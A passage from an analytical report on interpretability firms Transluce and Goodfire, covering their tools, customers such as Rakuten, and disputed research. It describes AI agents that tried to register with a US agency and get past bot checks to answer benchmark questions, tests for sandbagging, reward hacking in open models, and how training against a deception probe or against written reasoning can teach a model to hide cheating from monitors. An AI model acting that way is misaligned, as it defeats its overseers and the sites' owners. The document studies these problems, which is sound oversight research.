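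The audit is a good example of what looking inside a model can add, because behaviour alone would probably not reveal an unspoken belief of this kind. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to sell such a tool, since Anthropic built its own, has full access to its own models, and released the code and trained versions for popular open models.

In August 2026, Transluce extended activation oracles to models with a trillion parameters, about 125 times as many as the Llama model of 2024.

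#### A model that predicts experiments

The most ambitious plan, proposed in *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), is to train a single model on the results of a huge number of experiments on another model. Each experiment is a short computer program that can change the other model's input, alter its activations or train it further, and then measure its activations or answers.

One of Steinhardt's examples tests for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The program generates 20 tasks of a given type, such as moderately difficult coding problems. It runs the model on each task twice, once with a label marking the task as a safety evaluation and once without. Another model rates the answers from 0 to 10. If the answers without the label average more than 1.5 points higher, the program reports sandbagging.

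The oversight model learns to predict any of a program's outputs from the others. Given a kind of task T, it can predict whether the gap G will exceed 1.5. It can also work backwards from a large gap to the kinds of task that might produce one. By Bayes' rule,

P(T | G > 1.5) ∝ P(G > 1.5 | T) × P(T)

An investigator wants the first quantity because it points to situations where the model is likely to sandbag. Steinhardt's central hypothesis is that any well-defined question about oversight can take this form.

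Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running the program always gives the true output. The output is true, but the program may not measure what it was meant to. The safety label might make a model more cautious and its answers less useful without any intention to hide an ability, and the program would still label this as sandbagging.

Searching for rare results also produces false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and the label has no effect. A gap above 1.5 would occur by chance in about 0.9% of batches, so a search through 1,000 kinds of task would find about nine such gaps. Steinhardt's plan gives some protection against this because a person can run the code and examine the data. Repeating the experiment with new tasks would eliminate most of the chance results.

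Under the plan, Transluce would first use published research papers to generate experiments and train the model to predict their results. It would then give the model harder problems with answers that a computer can check, and finally teach it to answer questions in ordinary language. Steinhardt compares the intended growth to the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4. He also sets out checks to show at each stage whether the project is on track, which the plan needs because its central hypothesis about what a model can learn is unproven. Transluce's latest research in this area, *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction* (November 2026), is about predicting how further training changes a model.

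### Agents on the public internet

In September 2026, Transluce began publishing investigations of AI agents that it or its volunteers had noticed on the public internet. The first concerned early hacking attempts that had left traces on urlquery.net, a website that scans web addresses for malware. A week later, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* added similar cases in which agents appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from American and Canadian government websites.

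In an October investigation, Transluce named some of the models involved. Agents based on MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5 were working on public benchmarks. To get the information they needed, they tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and to get past checks designed to keep out bots. Transluce did not establish that any of them succeeded.

This is modest evidence of harm but fairly good evidence that agents will try to circumvent restrictions even when their task is an ordinary test question. The traces record what the agents attempted, but they aren't enough to determine whether an agent recognised the checks as a prohibition or treated them as one more technical obstacle. Interpretability might help answer questions like this.

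Investigators often can't begin to answer that question. In another October case, two automated workflows used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. One workflow had split its code across 42 web addresses. Transluce could not identify the model or its operator, so it had no activations to examine.

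### Broader research or a departure?

By November 2026, Transluce listed 29 publications in its research section. None of the section's categories is called "interpretability", and the neuron descriptions and Monitor now appear under "Training Models for Oversight".

| Year | Training models for oversight | Evaluations | Incident investigations | News and founding letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
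| 2025 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026 (to 6 November) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The first column overstates the work on internals because it includes projects such as a study of how to make a model produce an exact string of text. Judging mostly by their titles, two of the three research publications in 2024 were about model internals, as were four of the seven in 2025. Of the 16 in 2026, only the work on activation oracles and Steinhardt's plan clearly qualify. Three of those 16 are short posts on a volunteer blog, which exaggerates the drop in share, but evaluations and investigations have still grown much faster than the work on internals.

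That growth has taken Transluce into new subjects, including mental health and what frontier models know about their users. In 2025 it also worked on behaviours too rare to show up in ordinary testing. This work included a method for calculating a lower bound on how often a model's responses meet a given description, according to *3b1b Talent*, a recruiting page run by the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown. Transluce hired a head of governance the same year. According to its *Governance* page, it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that sets standards for their work.

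Transluce's stated purpose has changed less than its publications. In its founding letter, Transluce promised technology for understanding AI systems and "steering them in the public interest". In November 2026, it called itself a research lab "dedicated to steering AI's development in the public interest". In the newer statement, it puts more weight on public understanding of how models behave, gives rogue agents, child safety and manipulation as examples, and doesn't mention neurons or activations.

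Transluce has broadened its work while continuing interpretability research. It has studied behaviour since its launch, when one of its three tools trained agents to find prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour in another model. The founders already hoped to combine this work with interpretability, for example by searching for cases where deception-related features are active but the output shows no sign of deception. Apollo had a similar ambition but ended its interpretability work before achieving it. Transluce was still publishing new methods for reading activations in August 2026.

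In 2024, Transluce treated a readable description of every neuron as a valuable result in itself. By 2026, activations were one of several measurements in Steinhardt's plan, useful when they help predict what a model will do.

Access probably explains part of the change. Outsiders can read the activations of Llama, but they can see only the outputs of most leading commercial models. Sometimes, as with the agents on the public internet, they don't even know which model they are watching. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI will bring its staff closer to a frontier model, but they will be there to assess evaluations of behaviour.

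## Customer results: what interpretability companies have sold

Goodfire's best-documented customer is Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that uses a sparse autoencoder to find personal data in messages before they reach other systems. The filter costs far less to run than a large prompted model, but in tests a small model fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the task did at least as well as the filter. Goodfire's work on genomes, materials and training data is more ambitious, but there is less evidence that anyone has paid for it.

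### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024. It ran two of Meta's Llama models on Goodfire's servers, along with sparse autoencoders for reading the models' features, so developers could work with features without renting hardware or training an autoencoder themselves. Goodfire's *Quickstart* guide showed developers how to find features, edit them to make a variant of the model, and check which features were active in their own data.

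Developers could browse for features or describe the change they wanted in a short prompt and have Ember select the features. Contrary Research also describes a contrastive search, in which developers supplied pairs of example chats, one showing behaviour to encourage and the other behaviour to avoid, and Ember ranked the features that best separated them.

Goodfire's demonstrations used features both as controls and as detectors. In one, Goodfire turned down the celebrity features, and the model called Brad Pitt "a very interesting character" and left out his fame and life story. Another strengthened the model's refusal feature only when Ember detected a jailbreak. A third used just three features to classify financial news as good or bad for investors, with 75% accuracy. Each has an obvious cheaper alternative, such as an extra line in the prompt or a standard text classifier. Goodfire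 said early tests suggested that its classifiers might be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning, but gave no figures.

Steering also proved hard to control. In Ember's demo, weak steering had no effect and strong steering produced gibberish, with a narrow useful range in between. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, gave a geometric explanation on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Thinking in Silico*, 2026). Models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Adding a vector that points from Monday to Friday moves the activations in a straight line across the circle. Halfway along, they are near the centre (0.22 from it, if the radius is 1 and the days are evenly spaced), in a region that represents no day, so the model's output breaks down.

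Goodfire now tries to steer along the curve instead, but Balsam still called steering "cheating" as a solution, because it proves that a mechanism matters without fixing the model.

Goodfire has replaced Ember with Silico, a platform for people who train or adapt models, as its main product. API Evangelist, a website that profiles software interfaces, reports that the company is consolidating its interpretability work into Silico. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, Silico includes an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. The agent can look for the features behind a prediction, check for faults such as undertraining, and suggest changes to the training data or the model's design.

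Silico began as an internal tool at Goodfire. At its launch, a subscription cost $1,000 a month and included enough credit for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 per experiment. Balsam said the company was not making significant money at that price and hoped to lower it. About 830 full-price subscriptions would bring in $10 million a year, before computing costs.

Contracts are probably more important to its income. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said in an interview with Balsam that projects staffed by Goodfire's own researchers "can easily reach 7 figures". A $1 million contract would bring in as much as 83 one-year subscriptions. Balsam did not dispute Labenz's figure and said Goodfire would continue this work alongside the subscriptions.

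Silico's early users included Baseten, which was studying how to compress language models' working memory, and Prime Intellect, which was automating the later stages of training. Another user edited a model's weights to rescue a training run after the model started opening every answer with the same token. Only some of this work requires interpretability. Silico also manages computing clusters and automates experiments, so subscribers might be paying mainly for those features.

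Goodfire may no longer sell Silico by subscription. In September 2026 its website's menu listed three versions of Silico and a pricing page. The menu on the page for *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, has neither. It lists only language models and life sciences as products, with an invitation to talk to the team. The change could be a redesign, or Goodfire may have returned to selling mainly by contract.

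The table covers the projects with named partners for which the most information is public.

| Partner | Work | Comparison with a cheaper method | Who measured the result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Finding personal data in messages | Yes, including a small fine-tuned model | Goodfire and Rakuten | Goodfire lists Ember as the service provided, without a price |
| Arc Institute | Reading the Evo 2 genome model | Not stated | Goodfire | Not disclosed |
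| Prima Mente | Finding signs of Alzheimer's disease | Not stated | Not stated | Called a customer; sum not disclosed |
| Mayo Clinic | Genomic medicine | Not stated | Not stated | Not disclosed |
| Radical AI | Materials science | Not stated | Not stated | Not disclosed |
| Ai2 | Tracing behaviour to training examples | Yes, in a related experiment | Goodfire | No sale described; Goodfire used free public releases |

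### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten wanted to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to its AI agent. The detector had to be cheap enough to run on every message and had to miss very little. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train the detector on real messages, so it used synthetic ones written by a language model.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the system. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B reads each message alongside the model that answers it. For each token, the system takes the activations h from a middle layer and computes

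z = BatchTopK(W h)

Here W is the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. It turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 feature strengths, and BatchTopK sets all but the strongest to zero. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses z to label the token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none of them.

The team tested the detector on synthetic messages like those in its training data, on a mix that included synthetic messages formatted more like real ones, and on real messages. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data while building the detector, so the test on real messages is much more convincing than the first test.

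One measure was recall, the share of personal data that a method finds. Another was F1, which also takes into account precision, the share of a method's alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Alternative | How it compared with the sparse autoencoder probe |
|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | Much lower recall on real messages |
| Attention probes, a more elaborate type | Lower recall on real messages |
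| Small fine-tuned model (DeBERTa) | Equal recall on exact matches, higher on partial matches |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt | F1 of 51%, against 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini with a prompt | Similar F1 at about 10 times the cost |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with a prompt | Similar F1 at about 500 times the cost |

The 51% and 96% results came from the same Llama model, which shows that its activations contained information that prompting did not draw out. But the probe, unlike the prompted model, was trained on labelled examples, which explains some of the gap. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning can also work for this task.

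DeBERTa is the most important comparison for a buyer. It was trained on the same kind of synthetic data, is much smaller than Llama, and did better on partial matches, where a method had to flag at least half of an item as personal data of any kind. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a page for prospective customers, still advertises "best-in-class recall" and compares the system's cost only with that of prompted models.

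In the research post, Goodfire acknowledges that some customers should choose fine-tuning. It argues that a company already running Llama beside its main model can add more probes as detectors at almost no cost, without affecting the existing ones. A fine-tuned model needs more training for each new task, which might make it worse at the old ones. This is a good argument for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but it applies equally to probes on raw activations. Sparse autoencoder features also let people check what a detector relies on. Goodfire says the features were easy to interpret in this case, but did not publish those results.

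Rakuten deployed the system, and Goodfire calls it the first known business use of sparse autoencoders to guard a language model. Deployment is better evidence of a market than a favourable test, because Rakuten took on the cost and risk of running the system. The evidence would be stronger if Rakuten had also disclosed what it paid and whether it renewed.

### Genomes and materials

Goodfire has a different kind of customer for scientific models. People can ask a language model questions in words, but not a model that reads and writes DNA. A DNA model may also have learned something that scientists don't know.

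Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, was trained on DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on one of the model's layers and, according to Contrary Research, found features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, sites where gene-regulating proteins attach, and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Most features matched known genomic concepts well when Goodfire compared them. Evo 2 learned these concepts from the sequences alone, without labels.

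Goodfire later recovered the tree of life, the pattern of descent that links all species, from Evo 2's activations. Balsam reasoned that because genomes are a product of evolution, a model that predicts them well should learn something about how species are related.

Recovering known biology is useful for checking an interpretability method, but existing software can already mark genes in a genome, and researchers can build evolutionary trees by comparing DNA sequences directly. A drug company would pay for features that nobody had recognised before, and would have to confirm each one in the laboratory.

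Goodfire's work with Prima Mente comes closer to this. Prima Mente has a model of the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. According to The Cognitive Revolution, interpreting this model revealed new biomarkers (measurable signs) for Alzheimer's disease. To find out what interpretability added, researchers could train a simple classifier on the same patient data and test both approaches on new patients. If the biomarkers still indicated the disease in those patients and the simple classifier had missed them, this would be much better evidence of a market than the Rakuten filter.

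Goodfire announced a materials partnership with Radical AI in July 2025 and a collaboration on genomic medicine that September. The Cognitive Revolution lists the Mayo Clinic as Goodfire's clinical partner. The announcements show that serious organisations want to try the methods, but they don't yet show that these organisations will keep paying for them.

Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that giving a generative model feedback from its own internals produced about 30% more viable candidate materials. If each attempt costs the same, a laboratory could get the same number of viable candidates by generating about 30% more with the original model. The feedback is worth buying if it costs less than those extra attempts, or if testing the extra failures would be expensive.

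### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Companies that train language models often use preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes it more likely to produce the preferred one. A dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to read, and some teach the model things the developers didn't intend.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes how to find these side effects before training. Balsam's explanation starts from the idea that a model learns most of what it knows in its initial training, and that later training mainly makes some existing behaviours more likely. If so, the concepts active in a model while it reads a response help predict what training on that response will reinforce. Goodfire runs the dataset through the model, looks for concepts the developers did not mean to strengthen, and traces them to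 particular examples.

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that publishes its models' weights, training data and intermediate versions, described a test of this method in September 2026. Preference training had made Ai2's Olmo model more capable, but also more willing to help with dangerous requests framed as fiction or hypothetical questions. Goodfire traced part of this problem to pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one discouraged the model from answering. It then tested changes meant to reduce the problem while keeping the gains in capability.

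The method also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. No one would have thought to test for this change. Finding it demonstrates the method's main advantage over behavioural evaluation, which can measure only behaviours that someone has thought to test.

A related experiment gives a clearer comparison with other methods. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire used a probe to find the training examples that taught an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, to comply with harmful requests. Removing them and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected responses cut it by 78%. Removing the examples chosen by the probe worked better than removing those chosen by either of two other methods, one that uses gradients and one that uses a language model to judge each example. The probe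 method also cost a tenth as much, excluding the cost of training the probe.

But this may be an unusually easy behaviour to filter. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes tests on a newer Olmo model with 7 billion parameters, using a lightweight form of fine-tuning and 1% of a public training set. Many behaviours returned even when the model trained only on narrow material, such as coding examples. The researchers' best guess is that training switches the model into a general assistant-like mode, so no small set of examples is responsible. Refusal, the subject of Goodfire's headline result, was the main exception. The tests trained the model on single responses rather than pairs, so they don't refute Goodfire's result, but they suggest that a customer with a different problem might get much less from filtering.

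Ai2's account is a demonstration on freely available data, and both sides had something to gain from publicity. The potential buyers are companies with private datasets and expensive training runs. For them, predicting a fault could be worth much more than explaining it afterwards.

### The argument for a market

In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from a venture firm, Goodfire's chief executive Eric Ho argued that evaluations, prompting and fine-tuning leave dangerous blind spots. For Goodfire to build a business on this, five things have to be true:

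1. Buyers need to know why their models fail.
2. A model's internals reveal things that its outputs do not.
3. Using the internals works better, for the money, than prompting, fine-tuning and ordinary testing.
4. An outside firm can get access to the weights.
5. AI labs will not do all of this work themselves.

Ho defended the need for explanations with an analogy to early steam engines, which engineers built without understanding thermodynamics. Some blew up, and engines became safer and better once engineers had the theory. Roelof Botha of Sequoia objected that people have often used medicines and machines profitably without knowing how they work. Ho conceded that treating AI as a black box can get people "really, really far". His own example also supports Botha, because poorly understood steam engines still started the Industrial Revolution.

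Survey figures don't show whether customers need explanations of model failures. Contrary Research reports that 47% of organisations had suffered at least one negative consequence from using generative AI, and attributes this partly to the models' opacity. But a company whose chatbot gives wrong answers may just want a better chatbot. Rakuten needed to find personal data and didn't have to know why any model had failed. The need for an explanation is clearer when a company trains its own model, because knowing the cause of a fault helps it decide what to change.

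There is much better evidence that internals reveal things that outputs don't. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut, such as finding the answer key. Goodfire compared average activations on simple synthetic code examples with and without cheating:

v = (average of h with cheating) − (average of h without cheating)

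The direction v gives an internal signal of cheating. Probes for this signal caught cases that another language model missed when it read the agent's written reasoning. They also worked on tasks well beyond their training data.

Goodfire reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs for three leading open models on three benchmarks. Its broad definition includes a model copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. A buyer who counts only sabotage or stealing answers would find lower rates. The buyer would also need to know how often the probes raise false alarms, especially when the written reasoning looks innocent.

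Anthropic sees a similar need. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs may become a less reliable way to catch problems. One of Lindsey's examples is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

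Whether using a model's internals gives better value than the alternatives depends on the method and the task. Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record even against other ways of reading internals. Goodfire's Rakuten post summarises earlier comparisons, most of which went against them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that probes on autoencoder features do not usually outperform probes on raw activations. A Google DeepMind team and Apollo researchers studying deception found in 2025 that the autoencoder probes also did worse on unfamiliar data. The DeepMind team announced in the title of its report that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

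There is a theoretical reason not to expect much from the extra step. The features z are calculated from the activations h, so they can't contain any information about the answer y that h lacks. In the notation of information theory,

I(z; y) ≤ I(h; y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Converting h to z can only lose information or keep it. It can still help in practice by making the right rule easier to learn, and this should matter most when there are few training examples or when they differ from the real data.

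Rakuten's problem was of this kind, because the training messages were synthetic but the messages to be classified were real. Karvonen and colleagues at Tilde had also found an advantage for sparse autoencoders in 2024, in a coding task with limited data. Goodfire suggests other possible reasons for its result. Its dictionary was only 8 times as large as the layer, compared with 32 times in most earlier work. It classified single tokens, whereas others had classified whole prompts, and much of its data was in Japanese, which Llama handles less well. On English-only data, the raw-activation probes did better.

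Goodfire's staff don't present the Rakuten result as a general rule. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire discussed why classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes detect hallucination, harmful intent and even personal data better than autoencoder features do.

Other comparisons from 2026 are also mixed. Trained classifiers usually beat Shone and Dunlap's neurons, and a LoRA with enough examples beat Goodfire's manual edit. Interpretability did better in an auditing test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read the model's activations as text outperformed the baselines, and could succeed without seeing the training data that had caused the misalignment.

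So a model's internals seem useful for monitoring large volumes of text cheaply, and perhaps for investigating a fault that nobody has identified. For a well-defined task with labelled examples, fine-tuning is hard to beat. This is awkward for Goodfire, because the method with the best record, a simple probe, is also the easiest for a customer to build without help. A competent engineer could compute the difference between two averages in an afternoon. Finding good examples and running the probe on a trillion-parameter model takes more skill, and Balsam lists this kind of infrastructure first among Silico's offerings.

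### Access and competition from the labs

Goodfire can work on any model whose weights are public. Balsam said the company had repeated its data-debugging work on models as large as Kimi K3, and argued that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed considerably. Customers that train their own models can provide the weights directly, and they can run Silico on their own computers. The Rakuten system does not need the weights of the model that answers, because its detector runs the text through Llama instead.

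Goodfire can't use this arrangement to explain why a closed model misbehaved. It needs the developer's permission for that, as it does in its assessment of OpenAI's models.

The largest developers do a lot of interpretability work themselves. Balsam said Google and Anthropic already use probes to decide when to restrict a request or pass it to a less capable model, and thought OpenAI might be the exception. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to understand networks fully, but according to Lindsey it now gives more attention to catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Goodfire sells similar services.

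Smaller companies can also use free tools. Contrary Research mentions InterpretML, a software package, and the open-source work of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

Labs may still want outside help in an emergency, as OpenAI's talks with Goodfire after the summer 2026 breaches suggest. Companies that train or adapt models but can't afford an interpretability team are more likely to be steady customers. Prima Mente, Baseten and Prime Intellect are plausible examples. But there may be too few of these companies, or they may pay too little, to justify a valuation above a billion dollars.

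### What other firms sell

Tilde released its product Sieve in December 2024, about a week before Goodfire released Ember. Sieve was a set of tools for controlling models with sparse autoencoders, and it came out together with the coding study by Karvonen's team. By August 2025, according to Contrary Research, Tilde had shifted towards infrastructure that spreads the cost of training interpretability models, such as systems for collecting activations. Its natural customers are therefore others who do interpretability, a small market unless the field grows.

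Leap Labs started with software that showed what a model, such as an image classifier, had learned. It later turned to scientific discovery, with a system that trains models on a customer's data and uses interpretability to extract patterns that researchers may have missed. The customer gets findings about the data and may have no interest in the model. Goodfire's work on Evo 2 and Alzheimer's disease has the same commercial purpose.

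Guide Labs builds models meant to be interpretable from the start, with internal concepts that people can inspect and adjust. This avoids some of the work of reverse-engineering, but customers have to adopt its models in place of more capable or familiar ones. Ember required less change because it worked with models that developers already used.

Fiddler and Arthur sold explanations of models' decisions before large language models became common. Their early customers used models for decisions such as whether to approve a loan. A typical explanation estimates how much each input, such as income or past debt, contributed to the decision. The software can do this by changing the inputs and measuring how the output changes, so it doesn't need to reverse-engineer the network.

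Both companies ended up selling monitoring products in which explanations are only one function. The products track whether a model's accuracy is falling or its data has changed, and newer versions check the outputs of language models and agents for problems such as hallucinations or leaks of personal data. Weights & Biases, which Contrary Research also lists as a competitor of Goodfire, sells dashboards for tracking models and their training. The cloud company CoreWeave bought it in 2025. Goodfire's personal-data filter and reward-hacking probes resemble these monitoring products more than they resemble Ember's feature editor, so the company may end up competing with monitoring firms that don't look inside models.

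## Disputed research from Goodfire: training with interpretability and readable neurons

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to train models as well as to monitor models that are already trained. It calls the training plan intentional design, and described it as the first pillar of its platform when it announced its Series B in February 2026. In October and November, its researchers also claimed that people can directly read most of the neurons in modern networks. Both ideas would help Goodfire sell its products, and other researchers have disputed both.

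### Choosing what a model learns

Tom McGrath set out the plan in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published the same day as the funding announcement. He described ordinary training as guess-and-check, in which developers choose some data, train the model, evaluate it, adjust the data and start again. McGrath wants them to see what each example would teach the model and decide which lessons to keep.

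He gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic, but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, McGrath used the gradient, which shows how small changes inside the network would affect the loss. He gave each feature j of a sparse autoencoder a score:

sⱼ = average over tokens t of fⱼ(t) × (dⱼ · gₜ)

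Here fⱼ(t) is the strength of the feature at token t, dⱼ is its direction in the activations, and gₜ is the gradient at that token. A large score, positive or negative, means that training on the text would strongly affect that feature. The pirate text had large scores for features for pirate speech, but also for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So".

A developer might then try to delete the pirate part of the gradient. McGrath reports that this fails because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. He therefore looks for methods that avoid "fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that calculates gradients). He says that suitable algorithms exist and lists some that inspired Goodfire, but he does not describe Goodfire's own. He also concedes that developers could solve the pirate problem with ordinary methods, such as preference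 training on pairs of pirate and plain answers.

### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first detailed demonstration was about hallucinations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses, each gets a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. Checking a long biography takes a person or an AI model with web search, which is too slow and expensive for the number of answers training requires.

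Goodfire's researchers replaced the fact-checker with probes. A model's activations can contain signs that a claim is doubtful even when the model states it confidently. The team worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated, and the probes learned to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. The system has four steps:

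1. One probe marks the factual claims in an answer.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination.
3. If the probability is high enough, the system asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct the claim.
4. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections.

The score from step 4 forms part of the reward:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma reads the text and scores its legibility and relevance. The reward is the product of these scores and the probe's score, so a response that scores high on the probe but is unreadable or off-topic gets almost no reward.

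After 360 training steps, the team tested the system on 999 prompts not used in training. For each suspected error, Gemma generated 32 possible repairs, and the probes helped select one. The system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, according to counts made with Gemini.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
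| Repairs inserted into an answer prevent further errors later in it | 35 |
| Repairs retract or correct existing errors | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

Most of the reduction therefore depends on running the probes while the model answers. A customer who used the trained model alone would get the 10% reduction. The untrained Gemma, with the same detectors and its own repairs inserted into the answers, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Goodfire credited the result to reinforcement learning in its funding announcement, but more than half of the reduction was possible without it.

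The detectors also caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and about 15% of their alarms were false. Of the hallucinations they caught, Gemma corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and handled the other 42% badly.

The case for using internals is stronger on cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, and the team estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. But *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on Goodfire's website, puts the cost of the whole run at about $2,500. Either sum is small enough for a university group to repeat the training.

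The probes also beat Gemma's own written judgement. When the team used each method to choose among 256 repairs by the untrained model, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. As with Llama at Rakuten, the activations contained information that prompting did not reveal. For a buyer, a stronger test would compare the probes with a small fact-checking model trained on the same Gemini labels.

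The side effects seem small. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its errors by avoiding facts. With repairs inserted, the number fell to 59.1. Goodfire reported no degradation on standard benchmarks, and most scores hardly changed, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

Gemini both supplied the labels for training the probes and graded the final answers. If it labels a false claim as true, the probes can learn the same mistake, and the final grading will count the claim as correct. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but a group with no stake in the result could provide further evidence by having people grade the published answers.

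### Training against a detector

Many AI safety researchers object to this kind of training, which they sometimes call "the most forbidden technique", because it may teach a model to evade the detector. The opening post of *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion of McGrath's essay, argues that any interpretability tool eventually degrades when used this way.

Suppose a probe flags deception when w · h is large, where h is a model's activations and w is the direction the probe reads. Developers then train the model to keep w · h small. The model can do this by becoming honest, or by continuing to deceive while representing the deception in a direction the probe doesn't read. Both solutions earn the same reward, but the second leaves the developers with a deceptive model and a probe that no longer detects the deception.

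Some experimental evidence supports this worry. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Balsam and McGrath, connect it with OpenAI's findings on obfuscated reward hacking. OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for revealing in its written reasoning that it planned to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

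Goodfire's main safeguard is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training writes a response, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe takes the frozen copy's activations as input. Changes to the trained model's own activations therefore don't affect its reward unless its text changes too, which blocks the most direct way to evade the probe. The model could still learn to write text that produces misleading activations in the frozen copy, perhaps by using phrases that the probe associates with good corrections.

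Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked after training by running them on the trained model's own activations and using them to select repairs. The success rate was almost the same as when the probes ran on the frozen copy's activations, so training had not changed the activations enough to make the probes useless, although this comparison used only one training run. McGrath reported that the method had continued to work through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

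This was a fairly mild test, however, because the reward came from the probes that grade repairs. The training never directly rewarded Gemma for getting a false claim past the hallucination detector, so the fact that the detector still worked afterward is weak evidence about what happens when developers train against a detector of deception. The researchers accept that evasion might appear with further training.

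The objection may apply more strongly to McGrath's plan to choose among the parts of a gradient. One participant in the discussion thought this differed from penalising bad thoughts, because the developer decides beforehand what the model will learn. Another replied that it would help only if the developer could identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts nobody understood. Sparse autoencoders leave out some of the information in a model's activations, so that requirement is a serious problem for the method in the pirate example.

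Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that some ways of connecting internal signals to rewards could work well. He compared them to human compassion, in which people can feel rewarded by believing that a distant friend is happy. That reward depends on something inside the brain, yet compassion usually lasts through life. Byrnes did not think the comparison vindicated Goodfire's particular method, and he wanted a general theory of which designs are safe.

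In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda defended the research but was unsure whether developers should use its methods on frontier models. He, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and FAR.AI had all worked on similar methods. He also expected frontier labs to find them very awkward to add to their training systems. A commenter on the post suggested that the easiest customers would be companies that train their own models or adapt open ones. Goodfire already pursues such companies.

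#### Separate tools for training and testing

Using interpretability in training could also make it less reliable as a final safety check. Amodei had proposed keeping it out of training so that it could be used to test finished models. McGrath suggested using different tools for training and testing. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition require little enough computation to run at every training step, while slower methods, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model, could be used to examine the model before release.

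The two sets would have to fail in different ways. If both depended on the same assumption about how networks represent information, a model that evaded one could also evade the other. McGrath acknowledged this limit and called the possible solutions hypothetical.

Outsiders can repeat the hallucination experiment, because Gemma's weights are public and the paper describes the training, but they can't yet test Goodfire's unpublished methods for selecting parts of a gradient. A more decisive experiment would train several models for much longer against a detector of a behaviour that researchers had planted and could measure independently. If the detector flagged the behaviour less often while the behaviour continued, the objection would be right for that method. If the behaviour declined along with the detections, even when the model had an easy way to hide it, Goodfire's reply would be much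 stronger.

### The car-and-cat neuron

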